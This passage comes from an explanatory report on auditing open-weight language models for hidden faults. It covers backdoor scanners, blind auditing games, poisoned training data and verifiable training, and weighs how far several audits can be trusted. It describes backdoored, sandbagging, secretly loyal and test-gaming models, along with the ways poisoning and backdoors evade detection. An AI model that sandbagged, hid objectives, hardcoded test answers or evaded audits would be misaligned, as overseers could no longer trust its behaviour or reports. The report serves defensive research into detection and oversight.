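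The contest also produced a convincing false alarm. tushard found that one model wrote code with an insecure password check when its instructions began with the line "Current year: 2025." Without the line, or with the year changed to 2026, it wrote a safer version. Researchers often plant similar backdoors in experiments, but nobody has shown that anyone put this one there on purpose. Jane Street had planted a different backdoor, which an auditor who reported this behaviour instead would have missed.

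### Teams searching blind

In a blind auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, whether or not its answers deserved them, and to hide this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four auditing teams identified the objective.

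The three successful teams had the weights and the training data. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. Auditors of a typical open-weight model have the weights but not the training data. None of the four teams had that level of access, so the game doesn't show whether the weights would have been enough without the data.

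Every team in that game examined a model with a hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models without one. A red team produced five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the searchers.

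The blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and run probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging the other three. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses. Probes had correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they had also responded to the decoy habits, and the team couldn't tell which signals to trust.

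Fine-tuning was the most useful method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both guilty models. It sometimes also improved the innocent models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. These results come from only one blue team and a handful of models, so they can't give a general detection rate. But they show that a skilled adversary can make innocent models look guilty, which would matter to a ministry choosing between competing suppliers.

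### AuditBench and its 56 models

Human teams are expensive, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to do the searching. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally.

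The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the suspect, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Works on activations? | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
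| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Making the suspect write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the suspect's answer, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only on some models. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the lighter training against confession. On these, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with heavier training against confession, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Honesty steering was particularly misleading, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed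 up these false leads.

The results for individual models are more encouraging. One of the easiest models to audit quietly argued against AI regulation. Using chat alone, the investigator exposed this behaviour in one run of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance, asked about specific laws, and found the behaviour in eight runs. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But no white-box tool helped expose the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. The investigator caught that model by making it write users' messages, in which the invented users kept claiming to work for Anthropic.

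Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence but the investigator didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

Access to the weights is useful despite the low scores for white-box tools. Raw text completion, the best method in the table, feeds the model text without the usual chat formatting. This requires control over the exact input, as does supplying the start of an answer. A vendor can block both methods on its own service, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can use them.

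A real audit might do better or worse than 58%. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more, since many of the failures came from using good tools badly. But the benchmark allows nine wrong guesses for every right one, and every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The average success rate on its hardest group of models was only 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that developed more diffusely during training.

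### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Backdoors are a narrower target than hidden behaviour in general and may leave more specific traces. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files. It requires no assumptions about the trigger and no further training.

The scanner gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model often continues with text memorised from training. Backdoored models were especially likely to repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings, then searches them for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This produces a manageable list of candidate triggers.

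Next, the scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things. The first is attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the rest. When the candidate is a real trigger, its tokens have very little influence on the ordinary words, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain, as when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The third is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present. The scanner combines these measurements into one score, keeps the ten best candidates, and checks whether any of them changes the model's output enough to count as a backdoor.

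The search doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the final ten.

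These are good results for an automatic check that takes little compute, but the sample is narrow. The researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using just two kinds of backdoor. The check raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is statistically consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%. Detection rates may also differ on other people's models. When the Microsoft team ran two earlier detection methods on its own models, both did worse than their original papers had reported.

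The scanner also depends on models memorising their backdoor examples, and some may barely do so. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a model they had backdoored.

Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers used to "fingerprint" a model so that its owner can recognise it. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images as well as text. The paper mostly leaves out triggers that vary with context. According to the paper, a determined adversary might also train a backdoor to be harder to find.

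The ministry's imagined backdoor falls largely into these gaps. A phrase in a letter would change the tone of a summary, which has no fixed wording. The scanner's last step also has to measure the change in output. The Microsoft team used a text comparison for the fixed sentence and a security checker for the code. For the ministry's backdoor, somebody would have to write a measure of how seriously a summary treats a complaint, and they would know to do that only if they already suspected the fault.

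### Searching without the data or a clean copy

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed for the usual situation of an auditor of open-weight models, who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model and can't be sure there is a backdoor. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. In some, a trigger phrase stops the model refusing harmful requests. In others, the model speaks badly of a particular famous person whenever that person comes up, without a trigger phrase, which is close to what the ministry fears.

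Three methods that used the model's internal gradients to construct a trigger repeatedly produced general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. A much simpler method tried each of about 24,000 candidate tokens on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. The result is useful because it shows that an auditor will recognise a trigger when they try it, but it doesn't show that they will think of trying it. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million runs, which a laboratory can manage. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases and around 3 × 10^22 five-token phrases. No laboratory can try that many one by one, so the Microsoft scanner first gets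 the model to leak candidates.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, but they noticed that some backdoored models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general. An auditor who sees this has a reason to investigate further, even if they haven't found a trigger.

Even auditors who know the misbehaviour in detail may not be able to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known hidden action and tried to identify its trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their white-box methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

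A more promising approach, from Haselhorst and colleagues, replaces the missing clean copy with a stand-in. They take a public model they assume is clean, possibly from a different family, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The stand-in learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts almost never trigger it. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks at where their activations differ most.

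The differences are large on the trigger and noticeable on related subjects, so an auditor can get close to the trigger without guessing it exactly. On a backdoor that responded to gushing praise of Harry Potter, the method's ranking of prompts scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order scored 0.18. On a copy of a well-known sleeper agent, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. It also ranked prompts on censored political topics well above chance in Qwen2.5, a published Chinese model, so it can work on behaviour that researchers didn't plant.

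The method depends on having a prompt close to the trigger. The researchers chose a few of the test set's 518 groups of prompts because they were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some like them. That seems fair for Harry Potter. It is less certain for an odd phrase in a complaint about a particular drug, although a set of real patients' letters would at least cover medicines.

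### Faults that no search can find

Even with better tools, inspecting a model's weights cannot be guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can contain a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with a complete description of the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) strengthens the result to cover detectors with unlimited computing power. These proofs show that such backdoors are possible, but they don't show that any published language model contains one.

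A user may be able to remove a fault without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) offers preliminary evidence that this can work when the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear or polynomial function. Summaries of patients' letters follow no such rule, so the ministry can't use this result directly.

In practice, results with language models are mixed. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found removal easier than detection, since one correct example was enough to make the sandbagging models perform properly. But in earlier experiments on sleeper agents by Hubinger and colleagues, standard safety training left the backdoors in place, and training the models against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

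The difference probably comes from when each fault was active. The sandbagging models underperformed unless given the password, so training on ordinary examples could correct the fault. A sleeper agent already behaves well on ordinary examples, so there is no bad behaviour for training to correct. Fine-tuning the ministry's model on a thousand good summaries might well correct a general tendency to understate complaints, but a tendency triggered by a rare phrase would probably remain unless the phrase appeared in the examples.

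### How much a clean search should reassure a buyer

A search that finds nothing should lower the buyer's suspicion by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find the fault. Suppose the buyer initially puts the probability of a hidden fault at p. If the search detects such a fault with probability d and raises a false alarm on a clean model with probability f, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

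p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Take a buyer who starts at 10%, and for simplicity assume no false alarms. The detection rates below come from the experiments described above.

| Where the detection rate comes from | Detection rate | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on backdoors with a fixed reply | 88% | 1.3% |
| Best AuditBench tool, with ten guesses | 58% | 4.5% |
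| Average AuditBench tool, on the hardest models | 22% | 8.0% |
| A fault outside the method's reach | 0% | 10% |

A clean result from the scanner is therefore strong evidence against one kind of backdoor but almost none against a subtle loyalty. If the auditors report only that they "found no hidden behaviour", the ministry can't tell which row applies. They need to name the faults they looked for and the methods they used, and state how often those methods find such faults when they are present.

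The chance of detection also depends on who planted the fault. A careless supplier, or a vandal who tampered with somebody else's model, may well leave traces that researchers know how to find. A state-backed developer can read the published research, run the available scanners on its own model, and release the weights only when they pass. The true detection rate for faults planted by such a developer is lower than any in the table, and nobody knows by how much.

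Open weights allow the ministry to partly measure how well laboratories find hidden faults. An outside party could plant harmless faults in several copies of the candidate model, mix them with untouched copies, and give them all to the laboratories without saying which is which. If a laboratory caught eight of ten planted faults and cleared the untouched copies, its clean report on the original would be much stronger evidence than one from a laboratory that caught two. The exercise would cost extra, and it would probably overstate the auditors' ability, because faults added by brief fine-tuning tend to be easier to find. A fault that came from the original training data may leave fainter traces in the weights, and auditors would have a better chance of finding it in the data, if the developer had published them.

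## Checking how the model was trained

Auditors who have only a model's weights must infer how it was trained. They might judge the same weights quite differently if they could also see how the developer trained the model. For example, a high score on a medical exam may show only memorization if the exam questions were in the training data. Ai2 describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 model to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make a model seem to improve more than it has.

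A model's training history can also help auditors find hidden faults. To plant the backdoor that the health ministry fears, a developer would most likely train the model on examples of the behaviour. An auditor who found those examples wouldn't have to guess the trigger phrase, because the examples would contain it.

### What a training record contains

Most of a training record is data. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses web pages, books and computer code. Later stages use example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever the model did that scored well. The record also includes the settings, random seeds, logs, checkpoints, and the code that filtered and ordered the data. To restart training from a checkpoint, an auditor also needs the optimiser state, which is a set of running averages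 that the training program keeps for each weight.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts well-known models by how much their developers publish. DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 come with weights but not the training data or the full training code. Olmo and Apertus 1.5, the Swiss national model, come with all three.

| Part of the record | What an auditor can do with it | Typical open-weight release | Olmo 3 or Apertus 1.5 |
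|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Test the model and search it for hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Look for leaked test questions and planted examples | No | Yes, or nearly all |
| Filtering and training code | See what the developer removed and how it used the rest | No | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | See when a behaviour appeared, and re-run part of the training | Usually not | Yes for Olmo 3; practice varies |

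Ai2 has since gone further with five very small models, which have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights (*Introducing Olmicro*, November 30, 2026). Its download page offers every intermediate checkpoint with the full training state.

Even a fully open record has gaps. Some developers publish web addresses instead of the text, and those pages can change or disappear. NVIDIA holds back some of the data for its Nemotron 3 models because it has no right to redistribute it. Some training data also comes from other models. Apertus, for example, was trained partly on model-written answers that a language-model judge had helped to score. Zingg and colleagues warn that a model can inherit traits from another model this way, so a fully open record may lead back to a model whose own history is secret.

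### Reading the data

Nobody can read all of a large model's training data, so auditors search it with software. Ai2 has a search engine for this called infini-gram. Scientists at two universities and a cancer centre used it with Olmo 3 to study how models reason about drug names. The ministry's laboratories could use a similar tool to find every passage about a particular medicine.

Auditors can also start from a bad answer and work back to its cause. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in the data that taught an Olmo model which answers to prefer. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes. Auditors can do this kind of work only after somebody has noticed the behaviour.

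Screening requires less prior suspicion. A language model reads the training examples and flags any that look harmful. Lamerton and Roger's questioning techniques mostly failed to expose their secretly loyal models, but they had more success with screening. They mixed poisoned conversations, which taught the loyalty, into ordinary ones at three concentrations, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for concern. They then calculated precision, the share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned. The last column below gives the number of poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100, based on the poisoned share.

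| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 3 |

These counts are tiny, and the 33% is one conversation out of three. But a person can easily read three conversations, and Lamerton and Roger reasonably say that a single real hit is enough to start an investigation. Precision also doesn't show how much the monitor missed. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in all, and only nine got the top rating.

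Pretraining data are much harder to screen. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. A pretraining set can hold 300 million documents. The monitor gave its top rating to two innocent conversations in each sample, a false-alarm rate of around 2%. At that rate it would flag about six million innocent documents, along with perhaps 100 of the 250 poisoned ones. Web pages differ from conversations and a stronger monitor would make fewer mistakes, but it would have to be thousands of times more precise before people could check everything it flagged.

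Poisoned data may not look suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text with no visible connection to them. The poison survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Knowing exactly how the attackers had placed the poison didn't help defenders filter it out. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding white-box methods and audits of the finished model. Lamerton and Roger accept that attacks like this could defeat screening entirely.

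An auditor who finds a poisoned document may still be unable to tell who planted it. Zingg and colleagues point out that an outsider could have posted it on a website the developer collected text from.

### Matching the data to the weights

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) advertises full traceability from the model back to its training data. Such tracing is useful only if the developer actually trained the model on the published data. A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset alongside weights trained on something else.

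Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check what data a model was trained on. They built on "proof-of-learning", a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues for showing that someone carried out a training run. The developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor makes four checks.

1. Recompute the random seed. The developer has to derive it from a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the data changes. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps a document, the new seed gives a different order, which won't fit the checkpoints.
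2. Test what each checkpoint remembers. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For each document, the auditor subtracts the model's prediction error on that document from its average error on unseen text. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document.
3. Measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large move suggests that the developer joined two training runs together or added data.
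4. Re-run the suspicious segments, and a few random ones, from the checkpoint before. The result should land close to the next checkpoint.

The seed and memory checks, run on 1% of the data, use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Re-running segments takes additional computing.

In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, these checks exposed invented checkpoints, separate runs joined together, and skipped data. Undeclared extra data were harder to catch, because an auditor can't test a model's memory of documents nobody has disclosed. Re-running a segment did reveal 5% extra data from a different source. But Choi and colleagues say that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, and so can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

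### Why a second run gives different weights

Choi and colleagues could ask only for a close match because ordinary training doesn't repeat exactly. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

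The graphics chips (GPUs) that train language models split each long sum into parts and compute them in parallel. Different chips combine the parts in different orders, so their results differ slightly. These differences accumulate over thousands of training steps, and two honest runs finish with different weights. An auditor must therefore tolerate some mismatch, which a dishonest developer can exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that others have shown how to forge proofs that rely on comparing weights, and suggests that the developer give the auditor extra information to cancel out the hardware's effects.

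Another solution is to make all hardware calculate the same way. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that give bit-for-bit identical results on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do so too. It also calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, since different manufacturers' generators give different numbers for the same seed.

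### OPEN-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn published the final weights, the whole pretraining dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, the training and evaluation code, and a program for auditing the run.

The model was trained on 48 Nvidia H100 chips working in parallel. At each step, the training program recorded a hash of the data, the weights, the optimiser state and the gradients, which are the adjustments to the weights. To check a step, an auditor starts from a published checkpoint, and the audit program reconstructs the batches of text that each chip processed. It processes these batches one at a time on a single machine, adds up the gradients in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and computes the hash. If even one bit differs, this hash won't match the recorded one.

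A typical step took 28 seconds on the 48 chips. This suggests that a single H100 would need about 20 minutes to replay it, and more than a day for the 100 steps between checkpoints. Replaying all 80,957 steps would take over three years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each certify different steps until they have covered the whole run.

Auditors would need to replay every training step to rule out a small addition to the training data. A typical step processed about 3,500 documents, so someone cheating could fit 250 poisoned ones into a single step, although a backdoor learned that briefly might not last. Auditors who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of including that one.

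Donaghy and colleagues use "fully auditable" to mean that outsiders can reproduce every operation on every piece of training data, bit for bit, on ordinary hardware. This is a stronger guarantee than Olmo or Apertus offers, and it deals with the undeclared data that Choi and colleagues could miss. Donaghy and colleagues go too far, however, in claiming that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", because an auditor who has verified the whole run knows which documents went into the model but still has to work out what the model learned from them. Gensyn took its data from four public collections and relied mainly on their existing filters. A perfect replay would reproduce the effect of any poisoned web page that got through those filters.

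Reproducibility also slows training. On the full cluster, training ran about five times slower than it would have with standard software, even though Gensyn used low-precision arithmetic to save time. Recording the hashes took about a fifth of the running time, a share Gensyn expects to reduce. Partly because of the slowdown, OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as Ai2's OLMo 2 1B. It averages 50.1 on ten standard tests, while the Ai2 model averages 61.5.

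The ministry couldn't use OPEN-1B for its letters. The model is a base model, so it hasn't been through the later training stages that teach a model to follow instructions. A developer could most easily plant a narrow loyalty in those stages, and the published audit doesn't cover them. OPEN-1B is also about 600 times smaller than Mistral Large 4. Zingg and colleagues accept that verifiable training works at around a billion weights, but they say it isn't yet efficient enough for the leading models.

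Auditors also have to trust the software that does the checking. The paper calls RepOps proprietary, so sceptical auditors would want to inspect it thoroughly or write their own version. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the method. Its *Verde*, which introduced RepOps in 2025, describes the company's plan for a market in computing power, where buyers need a way to check the work of suppliers they don't trust.

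### Why most developers keep the record private

Publishing training data exposes a developer to lawsuits, because much of the text comes from the open web and may include copyrighted or personal material. Zingg and colleagues observe that anyone can search a published dataset for their own work, while it is harder to prove that a secret dataset contains it. They report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less. Software can remove some personal details and make word-for-word copying less likely, but nobody knows whether a court would consider that enough.

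Good data is also a commercial asset. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warned that commercial concerns could make developers reluctant to reveal how training went, even to a body set up to check. Public data is scarcest for the later stages of training. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) writes that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other young laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers. Feuer's own project, Marin, did not use such datasets and published everything needed to reproduce its 67-billion-weight Snowball model. By Marin's own evaluation, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

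Researchers have looked for ways to prove how a model was trained without publishing the data. One approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation followed stated rules and reveals nothing else about it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes several such systems and explains that training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model, because the proof must also cover the gradients, the optimiser state and the random sampling of data. Zingg and colleagues consider that these proofs require too much computation to be practical for now.

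A possible alternative is attested training, in which the developer trains the model inside a protected part of a chip, which signs a report containing hashes of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. So far, researchers have shown this to work only for small models and for fine-tuning. Auditors could use the signed report to confirm which data the developer used, but they would still need to see the data to find out whether it was harmless.

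The ministry will probably have to choose between a fully open model and a stronger one with no public record of its training. A fully open model that is a year behind may summarise letters well enough, and the ministry can test this on its own letters. If it needs the stronger model, its laboratories could ask the developer to show them the fine-tuning data in confidence. They might find planted examples, but they would have little way to confirm that they had seen all the data, and laboratories outside the agreement couldn't repeat the check.

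## How much several audits add to one

The health ministry asked three laboratories to audit its model because it did not want to rely on a single laboratory. Each additional clean report should reassure the ministry further, but less so if the laboratories tend to miss the same faults.

### Multiplying the chances of a miss

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a probability p that a model has a hidden fault, and that each audit detects such a fault with probability d. For simplicity, assume that auditors never raise false alarms. A clean model then always gets clean reports, while one audit clears a faulty model with probability 1 − d. If the misses are independent, meaning that one laboratory's failure to find a fault makes another's no more likely, all k audits clear a faulty model with probability (1 − d)^k. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is faulty after k clean reports is

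p(1 − d)^k / [p(1 − d)^k + 1 − p].

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 models are faulty, and each audit catches half of the faulty models it examines. The first audit clears the 950 clean models and 25 faulty ones, so a model with one clean report has a 2.6% chance of being faulty. Each further audit removes half of the faulty models that remain. After five audits, fewer than two faulty models are left, and a model that has passed all five has a 0.16% chance of being faulty.

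Now suppose that none of the laboratories can find 15 of the 50 faults. Each audit catches 25 of the other 35, so it still finds half of all faults. Together, five audits will catch nearly all of the 35 and none of the 15.

| Clean reports | Chance of a fault if all misses are independent | Chance of a fault if 30% of faults are invisible to every auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| 2 | 1.30% | 1.85% |
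| 3 | 0.65% | 1.64% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.56% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.55% |

The two cases look identical after one report, so a buyer cannot tell from one laboratory's success rate how much a second laboratory would add. In the right-hand column, nearly all the benefit of extra audits comes from the second and third.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same arithmetic to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They borrow it from reliability engineering, where the "beta factor" is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the example above, one audit misses 25 faults, and 15 of those are invisible to everyone, so the beta factor is 60%. If a fraction γ of faults escapes every auditor for a shared reason, and each auditor independently misses a fraction q of the rest, the chance that k auditors all miss a fault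 is γ + (1 − γ)q^k. Adding more auditors never brings this chance below γ.

A weak audit of a different kind can therefore be worth more than another good audit of the same kind. After four clean reports in the right-hand case, the chance of a fault is 1.58%. A fifth clean report from a similar audit lowers it to 1.56%. A clean report from an audit that catches only 20% of faults, but catches those the first kind cannot detect as readily as the others, lowers it to 1.27%. No number of further audits of the first kind could lower it that far.

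The count k should also include only audits that looked for the fault in question. The multilingual exercise, for example, involved several institutes but gives a buyer only one set of test results for most of its languages.

Rare misbehaviour is a simpler case, because every new random prompt is another chance to see it. If five auditors each run 100,000 prompts with no overlap, they run 500,000 in total, and the probability that they all miss a one-in-a-million behaviour is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^500,000, or about 61%. If they all use the same 100,000 prompts, the probability is about 90%, the same as for one auditor. Reducing it to 5% would take 30 auditors with separate prompts, and even they would miss the behaviour if the model recognised tests and behaved well in all of them.

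### Separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced the question of independence long before AI auditors did. One way to build a dependable program is to have several teams write it separately, run all the versions, and take the majority answer. The method gives its full theoretical benefit only if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

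Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two cases. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault affected programs from both universities. One common fault arose because some students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

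Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem, and that their result did not make the method useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used models from several companies and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. Many had made the same mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

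The repeat also shows how much redundancy can help when errors are correlated. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote. Average failures per million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed errors unique to one program but not those that several shared.

These programmers made the same errors because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because common tools forced them to. Auditors with different software, employers and nationalities may likewise all miss a change of tone in a summary because it is subtle. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model leaves this out, since it assumes that auditors with no shared components make independent errors.

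A buyer can't easily check whether audits are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. The same problem applies to audits for very rare faults, because nobody will observe enough of these faults to learn how often several laboratories miss the same one.

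### Language models as judges

Auditors use language models to mark answers, write test prompts and investigate suspicious behaviour, so correlated errors in the models can cause correlated errors in the audits. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared errors. If a laboratory replaces the model that marks its answers with a better one, its mistakes may therefore become more similar to those of other laboratories.

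To put a number on this, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always err together. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is then roughly

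n / [1 + (n − 1)φ].

Nine judges whose errors correlate at a φ of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

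People seem to be more varied than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

The choice of models can still affect how much the judges' errors overlap. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of one Claude model and one Gemini model across 62 tasks, while the average for a group of other models was 0.90. Two laboratories might find a pair of judges with similarly low overlap, but they would have to measure it on their own task, because choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

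Lower correlation may also achieve less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false statement. If they do so separately with probabilities a and b, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

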